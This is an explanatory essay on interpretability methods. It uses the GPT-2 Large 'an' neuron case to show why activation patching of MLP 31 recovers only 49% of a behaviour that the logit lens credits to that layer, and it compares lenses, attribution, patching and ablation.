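# Why patching one MLP layer recovers only part of a behaviour that the logit lens credits to that layer

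## The GPT-2 Large result: a jump at layer 31 and a recovery of 49%

Methods for finding which part of a neural network produces a behaviour do not always agree. GPT-2 Large, a language model with 774 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019, provides a small, clear example. In *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*, Joseph Miller and Clement Neo (2023) looked for the part of the model responsible for writing "an" instead of "a" before a word like "apple". They first used the logit lens, which reads the model's intermediate states as if they were its final ones, and found that the preference for "an" appeared almost entirely at the MLP of layer 31. They then used activation patching, copying that MLP's output from a run that preferred "an" into a run that preferred "a". This restored 49% of the preference, whereas it should have restored all of it if the layer 31 MLP were solely responsible.

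### The parts of the model

GPT-2 processes text as tokens, which are words and word fragments from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000 entries. A token that starts a word usually includes the space before it, so the two tokens at issue here are " an" and " a". Given a text, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. The model outputs one token at a time, so it produces " an" or " a" before the word that determines which is correct.

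GPT-2 Large turns text into logits through the residual stream, a running vector at each token position. The vector starts as a representation of the token at that position, and each of the model's 36 layers, numbered 0 to 35, adds to it twice. First, an attention layer adds information from earlier positions, which is how anything about "apple" can reach the position of a later word. Then an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer adds a vector computed from that position alone.

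An MLP layer consists of many neurons that work in parallel. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) gives the activation of neuron $j$ as $\sigma(w_{in}^j \cdot x + b_{in}^j)$, where $x$ is the residual stream after a rescaling, $w_{in}^j$ and $b_{in}^j$ are the neuron's learned input weights and bias, and $\sigma$ is GeLU, a fixed nonlinear function. Each neuron multiplies its activation by a vector of output weights, which has the same length as the residual stream. The layer sums the resulting vectors and a constant vector, then adds the total to the residual stream.

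After layer 35, the model applies the final normalisation, which rescales the residual stream, and multiplies the result by the output matrix, which holds one vector for each token. The logit of " an" is the dot product of the rescaled stream with the vector for " an". The logit difference, which Miller and Neo tracked throughout, is the logit of " an" minus the logit of " a". When it is positive, " an" is more probable than " a". It also equals the dot product of the rescaled stream with a single direction, the vector for " an" minus the vector for " a". This direction is the logit axis for the two tokens, and any layer can add a positive or negative amount along it.

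A layer can affect the answer directly, because its output stays in the sum and goes through the output matrix, and indirectly, because it changes what every later layer reads. Four attention layers and four MLP layers run after the MLP of layer 31 (MLP 31).

### Apples and lemons

Miller and Neo had some difficulty finding a prompt for which GPT-2 ranked " an" as the most likely next token, and they abandoned GPT-2 Small for GPT-2 Large. Their final prompt has two sentences. In the first, someone climbs a pear tree and picks a pear. The second begins the same way with an apple tree and stops after "picked", where GPT-2 Large assigned " an" a probability of 64%. The pear sentence is needed because without it the model favours other continuations, such as "picked up".

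Their difficulty reflects the model's bias against " an". When Miller and Neo ran GPT-2 Large on about 10 million tokens of varied text, " an" was its top prediction about 1,500 times, although the token occurred 12,000 times. Much newer models share the bias. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave Qwen-3 models sentences like "Someone who handles financial records is", where the natural next word is "an" because "accountant" follows. The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always predicted "a". Of the five sizes whose internals they studied, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, predicted "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it.

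For patching, Miller and Neo needed a second prompt, as close as possible to the first, on which the model prefers " a", so they replaced "apple" with "lemon". The run on the apple prompt is the clean run, and the run on the lemon prompt is the corrupted run. They borrowed this design from earlier work on indirect-object identification, a task in which a model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Using matched prompts with different answers lets the experimenter measure how far each part of the model shifts the result from one answer to the other.

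Miller and Neo first applied the logit lens to the apple prompt. They converted the residual stream after each layer into logits and plotted the difference between the logits for " an" and " a". The difference moved towards " a" over roughly the first thirty layers, then spiked sharply towards " an" after MLP 31. A commenter on the post estimated from the graph that the spike was about 1.5 logits high.

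Miller did not see the early drift towards " a" as a problem. He thought that much of the computation in those layers establishes that an indefinite article comes next, and " a" is the more common article. If he is right, the fruit affects the choice between " a" and " an" only at layer 31. This is plausible, but it is what he expected, and he did not test it.

### What the 49% measures

To patch a layer, Miller and Neo stored its output from the clean run, started the model on the lemon prompt, and at the chosen layer put the stored output in place of the one the model had just computed. Everything after that point ran as usual. They scored the result with the formula

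$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

in which each term is the final logit difference of the run it names. A score of 1 means that the patch restored the clean run's logit difference in full. A score of 0 means that it changed nothing, and a negative score that it pushed the model further towards " a".

When they patched each layer in turn, two MLP layers stood out. One was MLP 31, which recovered 49%. The other was MLP 0, which they set aside because researchers often find that the first MLP matters a great deal in GPT-2 models whatever the task. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher whose software they used, suspects that it acts as an extension of the table of token vectors. Among the attention layers, layer 26 seemed to carry information about "apple" to the position of "picked".

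The jump of 1.5 and the recovery of 49% are in different units, so subtracting one from the other is meaningless. The same commenter assumed the patching graph was also in logits, read the contribution of a single neuron in layer 31 as about 0.4, and asked where the remaining 1.1 had gone. Miller answered that the lens graph shows absolute logit differences, while the patching graphs show shares of the distance between two runs.

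The change in logit difference that a recovery score represents depends on that distance. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the clean run ends at a logit difference of +1 and the corrupted run at −2, 3 logits apart. A patch that raises the corrupted run to −0.53 has a recovery score of 0.49. It has moved the logit difference by 1.47, almost the height of the jump in the lens, but the model still prefers " a". If the two runs were only 1 logit apart, the same score would mean a change of about half a logit.

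These figures give only a lower bound on the real distance between the two runs. In the clean run, " an" had a probability of 64%, which leaves at most 36% for " a". A logit difference is the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities, so the clean run's final logit difference was at least about 0.58. The corrupted run's was below zero, because there the model gave " a" the higher probability. The two runs therefore ended more than about 0.58 logits apart.

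In the clean run, nearly all of the movement towards " an" appears at MLP 31. But patching the clean output of MLP 31 into the lemon run recovers only about half of the distance to the apple run, which is not enough to make the two runs behave alike.

### Neuron 892

The neurons of one MLP layer do not feed into each other, so Miller and Neo could patch them one at a time. A single one, number 892, recovered 50% by itself, a point more than the whole layer. Miller concluded that the rest of the layer was "entirely unhelpful" on this prompt. (How one neuron can match or beat the layer that contains it is a matter of other neurons cancelling out.)

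The neuron's output weights have a very high dot product with the vector for " an", the highest of any neuron in the model, which suggests that when active, it more or less adds " an" to the residual stream. The weights also align with close variants of the token, such as " An" and "an" without the space. Over the 10 million tokens of varied text, " an" was the top prediction more often as the neuron's activation rose, and nearly always when the activation was above 10.

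The 49% is more puzzling because neuron 892 seems to write the answer directly. If MLP 31 had instead acted through a long chain of later computations, it would be unsurprising for half of its effect to be lost when the rest of the model is processing a lemon sentence. Miller and Neo noted that the neuron could have worked differently, by lowering " a" instead of raising " an", or by adding an unrelated direction that activated a later neuron. The weights are evidence for the direct route, but they don't rule out that the neuron also acts through later layers, and Miller and Neo did not separate the two effects.

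Nanda raised this issue very early, as a judge of the Apart Research hackathon where the work began. Neo submitted the entry as *We Discovered An Neuron* under the user name clementneo. In his feedback, Nanda wrote that he was curious how much the neuron works together with later layers and how much it contributes directly to the logits. He found the patching results the most convincing part of the entry and the rest weaker evidence. He also objected that the entry switched the neuron off by flipping the sign of its activation. Ablation normally means setting an activation to zero or, better in his view, to an average or to its value on some other text.

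### Miller's guess about MLP 33

In his reply to the commenter, Miller asked why patching MLP 31 recovers only 49% when the logit lens makes the layer look as if it does everything. He wrote that he was not sure and did not find the result particularly surprising. He suggested that MLP 33 might add a good deal of " a" to the residual stream in the corrupted run, and that patching MLP 31 might not change that very much.

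MLP 33 may partly undo the patch. The patch replaces the output of one layer, but the text is still about a lemon tree, and the residual stream still contains whatever the other layers have derived from "lemon". MLP 33 reads that stream two layers later. If it responds mostly to the lemon material and only weakly to the new " an" signal, it will write " a" as before and pull the logit difference back down. This could explain some of the shortfall only if MLP 33 writes less " a" in the apple run than in the lemon run, since an equal push in both would cancel out of the recovery score. The guess is consistent with the lens graph, which Miller and Neo made from the apple prompt, where MLP 33 would add little " a" and so leave little trace.

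This explanation is still a guess. Miller introduced it with "It may be that" and gave no measurement of MLP 33 to support it. The 49% recovery it is meant to explain comes from one pair of prompts, in a project that started as a 48-hour hackathon. Another commenter asked whether the choice of " a" against " an" came from trying many simple tasks and reporting the one that worked. The reply was that it was the first thing they had looked at. Neo also said that patching can only show how much the neuron matters on this particular prompt. The project used a wider text sample and the output weights to make up for that, but these are evidence about what neuron 892 does in general and don't explain why the recovery stopped at 49%.

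Nobody appears to have published a test of the guess since. As of July 2026, no comment under the post reported a replication or a measurement of MLP 33, and the closest published papers address other questions. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, patched the MLP layers of GPT-2 Large, but they studied factual recall. Neo's own follow-up, *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (Neo, Cohen and Barez, 2024), examines which upstream attention heads activate neurons like number 892. Neo and his配 colleagues call these next-token neurons because their output weights line up with the vector of one particular token. For most tokens, the best-matching neuron in GPT-2 Large is in a late layer, and they drew their sample from the last five layers, 31 to 35. Neurons in this part of the model, which includes MLP 33, commonly write for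 or against single tokens. That makes the guess somewhat plausible, but it does not show that any of these neurons writes " a" on the lemon prompt.

Hanna and Ameisen studied the most similar behaviour, though in different models. In Qwen-3 they found features (directions that each stand for one concept) for the planned noun, such as "accountant". Setting these features to zero made the model worse at choosing "an". The damage was much smaller when they froze all the other features, leaving only the direct path to the logits. Boosting the noun features under the same restriction hurt about as often as it helped. Much of the planned noun's effect on the article therefore passes through other features. The comparison with GPT-2 Large is loose, because a feature for "accountant" acts a step earlier than a neuron that writes " an" directly. The intermediate features also made the correct article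 more likely, whereas Miller's MLP 33 would be making it less likely.

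## What the logit lens credits to a layer

The jump at layer 31 comes from a graph of logit lens readings, so its meaning depends on what the lens measures. nostalgebraist introduced the method in *interpreting GPT* (2020) after noticing that many of GPT-2's intermediate states decode to sensible words. In the largest GPT-2 model, with 48 layers, the earliest states sometimes decoded to nonsense, later ones decoded to words of the right part of speech, and the final prediction often took shape well before the last layer. nostalgebraist described the readings as what GPT "believes" after each step of processing, but warned that the states probably hold other information that logits over tokens cannot show.

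### The calculation

Take the residual stream $r$ at the last token position, after whichever layer is of interest. The final normalisation in GPT-2 is a LayerNorm. It subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma(r)$, multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. After the output matrix, the logit difference is

$$\text{reading}(r) = \frac{v \cdot r}{\sigma(r)} + b$$

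Here $v$ is the logit axis, with the gain multiplied in and the mean removed. The constant $b$ comes from the learned bias and is the same at every layer. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean or add a bias, so $b$ is zero in those models.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose et al., 2023) shows that the logit lens sets everything later layers add to the stream to zero. The model's real logits come from normalising the current stream plus those additions. The reading after MLP 31 is therefore the logit difference that GPT-2 Large would produce if its last four layers added nothing.

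### Readings, steps and attributions

Three measures built on this formula are easy to confuse. The cumulative reading applies the formula after a given layer, so it includes everything the layers have written up to that point. The step is the change in the cumulative reading from just before a layer to just after it. Direct logit attribution takes only the layer's own output and divides it by the scale of the stream at the end of the model.

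Miller and Neo plotted cumulative readings, and the jump they found is a step. If $r$ is the stream before MLP 31 and $m$ is the layer's output, the step equals

$$\frac{v \cdot m}{\sigma(r+m)} + v \cdot r\left(\frac{1}{\sigma(r+m)} - \frac{1}{\sigma(r)}\right)$$

The left term is what the layer wrote along the logit axis. The right term arises because adding $m$ changes the scale of the whole stream, which changes the reading of everything that earlier layers wrote, so a layer can cause a step even if it writes nothing along the axis.

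Direct logit attribution avoids this by using one scale throughout, $\sigma_{\text{final}}$, the standard deviation of the stream after the last layer. The attribution of MLP 31 is $v \cdot m / \sigma_{\text{final}}$. The final stream is the starting vector $x$ plus the outputs $c_1$ to $c_{72}$ of the 36 attention layers and 36 MLP layers, so

$$\text{final logit difference} = b + \frac{v \cdot x}{\sigma_{\text{final}}} + \sum_{i=1}^{72} \frac{v \cdot c_i}{\sigma_{\text{final}}}$$

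This sum is exact. Each $c_i$ already includes the layer's learned biases, which need separate terms only when the layer is split into neurons or attention heads. The steps also add up once the reading of the starting vector is included, but only because each step begins where the previous one ended, and each still uses a different scale.

An invented example shows how much the measures can differ. Suppose that $b$ is zero, and that before MLP 31 the stream has $v \cdot r = -10$ and a scale of 10, so the reading is −1. The layer writes +20 along the axis and the scale rises to 12.5, so the reading becomes +0.8, a step of 1.8. The write accounts for 1.6 of that step, and the other 0.2 comes from the larger scale, which shrinks the old −1 to −0.8. If the scale reaches 20 by the end of the model, the direct attribution of the same write is only 1.0.

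In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) fixed the scale this way to measure each layer of a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. With the scale fixed, a layer's effect on the logits is linear in its output. They showed that this effect corresponds to the layer's direct effect, the part of its influence that reaches the logits without passing through any later layer.

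### Why an attribution is not a share of the work

The attributions add up exactly, but they can't be read as shares of a whole because some of them are negative. Suppose everything before MLP 31 contributes −1.2, MLP 31 contributes +1.5, and everything after it contributes +0.3. The final logit difference is 0.6, and MLP 31's contribution is 250% of that. The apple prompt may well look like this, because the logit lens reading drifted towards " a" for about thirty layers before MLP 31 reversed it. A layer can therefore supply nearly all the movement towards " an" without being responsible for 100% of the behaviour.

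Large cancellations are common. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, split the logit of the predicted token into contributions from single neurons and single attention channels in eighteen models. The contributions against the predicted token added up to a median of seven times the net. Measured against the total of absolute values, a single prediction seemed to depend on somewhere between 3,000 and 200,000 components. Measured against the net, it depended on dozens. (For whole layers the cancellation would be milder, because opposite contributions inside one layer cancel before anyone compares the layers.)

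Oskin also checked which components the model needed. In the small model the paper focuses on, 53 components supplied 90% of a prediction, but removing 13 was enough to change it. Keeping only eight and setting every other neuron and attention channel at that position to zero still produced the original prediction. So we can't predict the effect of an intervention even from an exact accounting of the final logit.

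### A head that writes the same thing everywhere

The lens graph covers only the apple prompt, so it doesn't show what MLP 31 writes when the fruit is a lemon. If the layer's output were identical in the two runs, the graph would still show the full jump, but patching that output would change nothing.

In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found an attention head much like this, head 2 of layer 0 (L0H2) in a small four-layer model called GELU-4L. They measured how much of the head's output remained at each later point by projecting the residual stream onto that output. Nearly all of it remained through layer 1. Six of the eight attention heads in layer 2 then wrote in the opposite direction and together erased a median of about 91% of it across 300 text samples.

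The erasing heads were reacting to L0H2's output. When Janiak and colleagues removed that output from the information these heads copy, 91% of L0H2's output remained after the attention layer, compared with 12% normally. One suggested reason is that erasing old material frees up room in the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than the components writing to it.

Erasure makes direct logit attribution misleading because the method counts a head and the heads that erase its output as separate contributors. Janiak and colleagues used the model's top two predictions at every position of 30 text samples and found that the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution. The correlation between L0H2's contribution and that of the erasing heads was −0.70.

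They then wrote four prompts to exploit this. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", where the model preferred " bottom" to " top" by 1.07 logits. According to direct logit attribution, L0H2 helped produce that preference. But when they replaced the head's input with input from unrelated texts, its attribution stayed the same, so the head could not have been using the prompt's content. The same replacement had a large effect on the other heads with high attributions.

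Janiak and colleagues recommend testing prompts that have different correct answers and combining attribution with activation patching. Miller and Neo's patching experiment is a check of this sort. It rules out the possibility that MLP 31's output is the same for apples and lemons, because patching such an output could not have recovered 49%. But the layer may still write some " an" on the lemon prompt, and the apple graph would include that part in the layer's contribution.

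If a later layer erases what MLP 31 wrote in the apple run, the cumulative reading should rise at MLP 31 and then fall at that later layer. But the graph cannot show erasure that occurs only in the lemon run after the clean output is patched into it.

### Effects through later layers

MLP 31 may also change what the last four layers write. Direct logit attribution omits this effect. The cumulative readings include what those layers write but credit it to them, even if they wrote it only because of MLP 31.

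McGrath and colleagues tested how much this matters by comparing direct attribution with ablation on prompts about facts. They expected ablation to have at least as large an effect, since it removes a layer's direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, ablation had a smaller effect. The two measures were also poorly correlated except in the late layers. MLP 31 is a late layer, which is mildly reassuring about the lens, but measures that correlate well across prompts can still differ on any one prompt.

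### Would a better lens remove the puzzle?

Another objection to the logit lens is that intermediate layers may not use the same directions as the output. As nostalgebraist pointed out, a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute exactly what GPT-2 computes, but the lens would show gibberish. Such rotations are less likely because each layer only adds to the residual stream, which makes it easy to leave a direction unchanged, and because training usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

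Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens works reasonably well for GPT-2 but gives implausible predictions for several other models, including GPT-Neo and BLOOM. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction in more than half of the layers was often the token the model had last read. They also found that the lens systematically favours some tokens over others. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average predictions differed from the model's by about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the final predictions of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ by 0.0068 bits on the same measure. If GPT-2 Large has even a modest bias of this kind, some of the early drift towards " a" may be an artefact of the lens.

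Belrose and colleagues addressed this with the tuned lens, which learns a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $k_\ell$ for each layer $\ell$, then applies the logit lens to $A_\ell r + k_\ell$ instead of to $r$. The vector approximates what later layers add on average, and the matrix translates the layer's directions into those of the output. Training adjusts both to match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. The tuned lens's predictions were more accurate and much less biased than the logit lens's. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, Belrose and colleagues erased the directions that most affected the tuned lens's predictions, one at a time. Directions with larger effects on the lens's predictions also tended to have larger effects on the model's, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

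On the apple prompt, though, a tuned lens might only shrink the jump or move it earlier, without any change in the model. The lens is trained to predict the model's answer from any available information. Attention layer 26 seems to bring information about "apple" to the final position, and the lens could learn that such information tends to lead to " an", so it would predict " an" before any layer has written it.

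Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, saw this happen in Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a prompt where the model had to work out "Mars" before it could answer "red", the tuned lens already showed "red" 38% of the way through the layers. They proposed a different correction, the Jacobian lens, which comes closer to what patching measures. A small change to the residual stream at one layer causes some change in the final stream, and a matrix called the Jacobian gives the size and direction of that change. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this matrix over token positions $t$, all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards, and a thousand text samples:

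$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial r_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial r_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The lens multiplies the residual stream by $J_\ell$ before applying the normalisation and output matrix. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the result is the ordinary logit lens. Otherwise, the result includes the average response of later layers, which the logit lens leaves out.

The two lenses may not differ much at the depth of MLP 31. The layer is almost 90% of the way through GPT-2 Large, and Gurnee and colleagues found that the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses converge in the last few layers. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) compared the logit lens and Jacobian lens directions for the same words in Gemma-3-4B-it, a 34-layer model. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.06 at layer 8, 0.51 at layer 27 and 0.79 at layer 33. The lenses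 could still disagree somewhat at MLP 31, but the objection about unfamiliar directions is much weaker there than in the middle of a model.

Zahedi and colleagues also added a word's logit lens direction to the residual stream at the last position. From layers 6 to 8 onwards, that word became the top prediction in at least 90% of cases, so a write along an output direction can persist through most of a model. However, the added vectors had the same norm as the residual stream, and a single layer's output may not persist as well.

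Their other edits show why a word's being readable at a position is weak evidence that the model uses it there. For questions about the capital of the state containing a US city, such as Dallas, both lenses showed the state ("Texas") at the last position. Swapping it there for another state produced the new state's capital in at most 8% of cases. The same swap at the city's position, in an earlier layer, succeeded in 92%.

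The Jacobian before averaging is the part of the Jacobian lens that can help explain the 49%. Computed on the lemon run alone, it would estimate how a small change in MLP 31's output affects the final stream, including the reactions of the last four layers. Patching measures the effect of a large change through the same routes. The averaged matrix is less suitable because it includes effects on later positions, which don't matter for the token after "picked". Gurnee and colleagues also found the Jacobian lens the worst of the three at matching the model's next-token prediction, and *Silent Alarm* (2026) cautions against treating the lens's output as that prediction. As *REVEAL* (2026) notes, the effect of the final normalisation depends on the context, so averaging changes in the residual stream is also not the same as averaging changes in the logits.

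Averaging over texts is the bigger problem. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the individual Jacobians it averages, and they illustrate the difference in four open models. They show that averaging favours directions whose effects are large and consistent across contexts, and suppresses effects that vary from one context to another. If MLP 33 pushes towards " a" mainly because the text is about a lemon, a matrix averaged over a thousand unrelated texts would contain little trace of that effect.

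## What patching and ablation measure

The logit lens only reads a run, whereas patching and ablation change it. What these interventions measure depends on which run the experimenter changes, what they replace the layer's output with, and which later layers they allow to respond to the change.

### Restoring, removing and ablating

Let $f_{\text{apple}}(m)$ be the final logit difference when the model runs on the apple prompt with the output of MLP 31 set to $m$, and let $f_{\text{lemon}}(m)$ be the same quantity for the lemon prompt. Let $m_a$ and $m_l$ be the layer's own outputs on the apple and lemon prompts. The clean run gives $f_{\text{apple}}(m_a)$ and the corrupted run gives $f_{\text{lemon}}(m_l)$. A restoring patch gives $f_{\text{lemon}}(m_a)$, and a removing patch gives $f_{\text{apple}}(m_l)$. Miller and Neo's 49% comes from a restoring patch.

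In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) call a restoring patch denoising and a removing patch noising. Denoising shows whether an output is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising shows whether it is necessary. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, treats any shift towards the other run's answer as evidence that the patched activation was causally sufficient. That wording suits a full recovery, but the apple output of MLP 31 recovered only about half of the difference between the two runs.

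Ablations need no second prompt with a different answer. The table compares them with the two patches.

| Intervention | Run that changes | Replacement for the layer's output | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring patch | Corrupted | Its output in the clean run | Is this output enough to bring the behaviour back? |
| Removing patch | Clean | Its output in the corrupted run | Does the behaviour depend on how this output differs between the two prompts? |
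| Zero ablation | Clean | Zeros | What can the model do without anything the layer writes? |
| Mean ablation | Clean | Its average output over a set of texts | What can the model do without the part that varies across those texts? |
| Resample ablation | Clean | Its output on another text, usually repeated with several texts | What can the model do when this output comes from the wrong text? |

Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, one prompt is a question about which country Angela Merkel leads, and the other is the same question about Joe Biden. Patching between them finds components that distinguish the two people, but not those that establish that the answer is a country. Patching between the apple and lemon prompts likewise misses any contribution MLP 31 makes to predicting that an article comes next. Zero ablation would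 remove any such contribution too.

Zero is an arbitrary replacement, though. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied indirect-object identification, the task of choosing between two names, in GPT-2 Small. They found that zero ablation gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a layer's average output as a constant. They used mean ablation instead, which keeps that constant.

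The choice of texts to average over matters because the average keeps what they have in common. Every sentence in the name task repeats one of the names, so an average over those sentences would have preserved the information that a name was repeated. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. Averaging MLP 31's output over sentences that all call for " an" would similarly keep most of the layer's contribution to " an".

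Resample ablation replaces a layer's output with its output on another prompt instead of an average, so the result varies with the prompt chosen. McGrath and colleagues replaced each layer's output with its output on 15 other prompts. On average this brought the layer's own contribution to the answer close to zero, but the effect differed a lot between replacements. A removing patch is a resample ablation with a single, deliberately chosen text. Miller and Neo's restoring patch also used a single pair of prompts, so a different fruit could have given a noticeably different percentage.

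Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching over zero and mean ablation, partly because patching tends to keep the model closer to states it enters on ordinary text. But a patched run still combines activations that no single sentence would normally produce together, such as a residual stream full of information about lemons and an MLP 31 output computed for apples.

### When restoring and removing disagree

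Restoring a layer and removing it would give the same percentage if the layer's contribution did not depend on the rest of the model. Suppose instead that components A and B both feed a third component, and only the third affects the output directly.

If a third component needs only one of A and B, restoring A in the corrupted run recovers the whole behaviour, while removing A from the clean run has no effect because B is still there. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an OR gate. If the component needs both, which they call an AND gate, restoring A recovers nothing because B is still corrupted, and removing A from the clean run eliminates the behaviour.

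Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) add the ADDER gate, in which A and B contribute separate amounts, in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. They built all three gates in a one-layer toy model. A and B each output 1 when present and 0 when ablated, except that B outputs 1.5 when present in the ADDER gate. The third component applies a function to the sum of their outputs, $x$. This function uses ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The percentages below follow from their settings.

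| Case | Function of $x$ | A alone | B alone | Both | Restoring A recovers | Removing A costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either suffices | $1-\text{ReLU}(1-x)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| Both needed | $\text{ReLU}(x-1)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% | 100% |
| Additive | $\text{ReLU}(x)$ | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 40% | 40% |

An intermediate case is $\text{ReLU}(x-0.5)$, where $x$ is the sum of two inputs, A and B, each equal to 1 when present. The output is 0.5 with A alone and 1.5 with both, so restoring A recovers a third of the output and removing A reduces it by two thirds. We therefore can't infer from a recovery of 49% how much of the preference for " an" a removing patch at MLP 31 would eliminate. That patch would measure how much of the preference the rest of the apple run can produce when MLP 31's output comes from the lemon run.

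Chen and colleagues looked for the three cases in GPT-2 Small on the name task. They searched for important connections between components both by removing connections and by restoring them. They classified connections found only by removal as both-needed, those found only by restoration as either-suffices, and those found by both methods as additive. They then removed one or two connections into the same component and measured how much the model's output distribution changed.

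In the both-needed group, removing two connections did about as much damage as removing one. In the either-suffices group, removing one did little damage. In the additive group, removing two did much more damage than removing one.

The either-suffices result partly follows from the sorting, since the either-suffices group consists of connections that the removing search had already classified as unimportant. The both-needed result is better evidence, because the sorting does not guarantee that a second removal adds little. The sorting also relies on the two searches returning the same number of connections. If one returns many more, additive connections end up in the wrong group.

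Additive connections contributed the most to the output and often came from MLPs. The additive case is therefore a reasonable first assumption for MLP 31, which adds its output to the residual stream. But later layers apply nonlinear functions to that stream, so their responses could produce either of the other two cases.

Wang and colleagues could remove any one MLP after the first without much harm to GPT-2 Small's performance on the name task, but the model could not do the task when they removed all of them. The MLPs may be able to compensate for one another, or each may add a small amount that the model can do without. These cases can be hard to distinguish using single ablations.

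Restoring and removing also differ when components act in sequence. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". Removing the head's output, the neuron's output or either word's vector breaks the behaviour. Of these, only the neuron's output is enough to restore it on its own, because its value from the clean run already reflects the copied "Nobel".

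The 49% recovery at MLP 31 therefore includes whatever earlier layers, such as attention layer 26, contributed to that layer's output in the apple run. Some of the difference between apple and lemon must also reach the last layers without passing through that output. If all of it passed through, copying the output would have made the rest of the lemon run identical to the apple run, and recovery would have been 100%.

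### Direct, indirect and total effects

McGrath and colleagues separate a layer's direct influence from its influence through later layers by defining three effects as interventions. Let $Y(m, D)$ be the final logit difference on the lemon prompt when MLP 31 outputs $m$ and the later layers output $D$. Let $D_l$ be what those layers output in the ordinary lemon run, and $D'$ what they output once they have responded to the patch. Then

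$$\text{total effect} = Y(m_a, D') - Y(m_l, D_l)$$

$$\text{direct effect} = Y(m_a, D_l) - Y(m_l, D_l)$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = Y(m_l, D') - Y(m_l, D_l)$$

To measure the direct effect, the experimenter patches MLP 31 and holds every later layer at its original output. To measure the indirect effect, the experimenter keeps MLP 31 at its original output and sets the later layers to the outputs they would have after the patch. An ordinary patch lets the later layers respond to the change in MLP 31, so it measures the total effect. The recovery score is this total effect divided by the difference between the clean and corrupted runs.

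The logit lens is closer to the direct effect. With the final scale $\sigma$ fixed and $v$ as the logit axis, the outputs of the other layers cancel in the subtraction, leaving

$$\text{direct effect} = \frac{v \cdot (m_a - m_l)}{\sigma}$$

Direct logit attribution gives $v \cdot m_a / \sigma$, which is the same expression with $m_l$ set to zero. This equals the direct effect of restoring the layer's output after a zero ablation. McGrath and colleagues consider the missing $m_l$ term usually negligible if the replacement comes from a prompt on which the layer does not favour the same token. The apple and lemon prompts may not meet that condition, since MLP 31 may add to the " an" logit on both.

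A real patch also changes the scale slightly, so the lens reading is approximate even when $m_l$ is negligible. The step in Miller and Neo's graph is a rougher approximation because it uses a different scale.

With the scale fixed, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the apple output of MLP 31 has a direct effect of +1.5 in the lemon run, and that later layers respond by writing 0.4 less along the axis. The total effect is then 1.1. McGrath and colleagues point out that every change in the logits comes from some component's direct effect. An experimenter can therefore measure MLP 31's indirect effect of −0.4 as a change in the direct effects of the later layers.

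Direct and total effects can differ greatly for components early in a sentence. A layer's output at "apple" has no direct effect on the logits after "picked", because only attention moves information between positions, but its total effect could still be large. MLP 31's output at "picked" can affect those logits directly.

### Patching one route at a time

Path patching isolates a route by changing a component's output only as seen by chosen receivers. Wang and colleagues introduced it for language models, and Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended it to any set of routes. Their example is a model with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to a residual stream that starts as $x$. The final output is

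$$f_1\big(f_0(x)+x\big) + f_0(x) + x$$

The input appears four times, once for each route through the model. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues label the copies separately:

$$f_1\big(f_0(x_3)+x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

An experimenter can now feed the corrupted prompt to some copies and the clean prompt to the others. Changing only $x_1$ gives the direct effect of $f_0$'s output, because $f_1$ still receives the old version. Changing only $x_3$ gives the indirect effect through $f_1$, and changing both gives the total effect. The number of copies grows quickly with the number of layers, but patching a single connection only requires subtracting the sender's old output from the receiver's input and adding the new one.

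To isolate the direct effect of MLP 31, an experimenter would pass its apple output only to the final normalisation and output matrix, while every later layer keeps its lemon output. Heimersheim and Nanda explain why this can be more informative than an ordinary patch. Component A may affect the output only through component B, or it may affect the output directly while B amplifies or partly cancels A's signal. An ordinary patch at A can give the same result in both cases, but a patch on the direct route has an effect only in the second.

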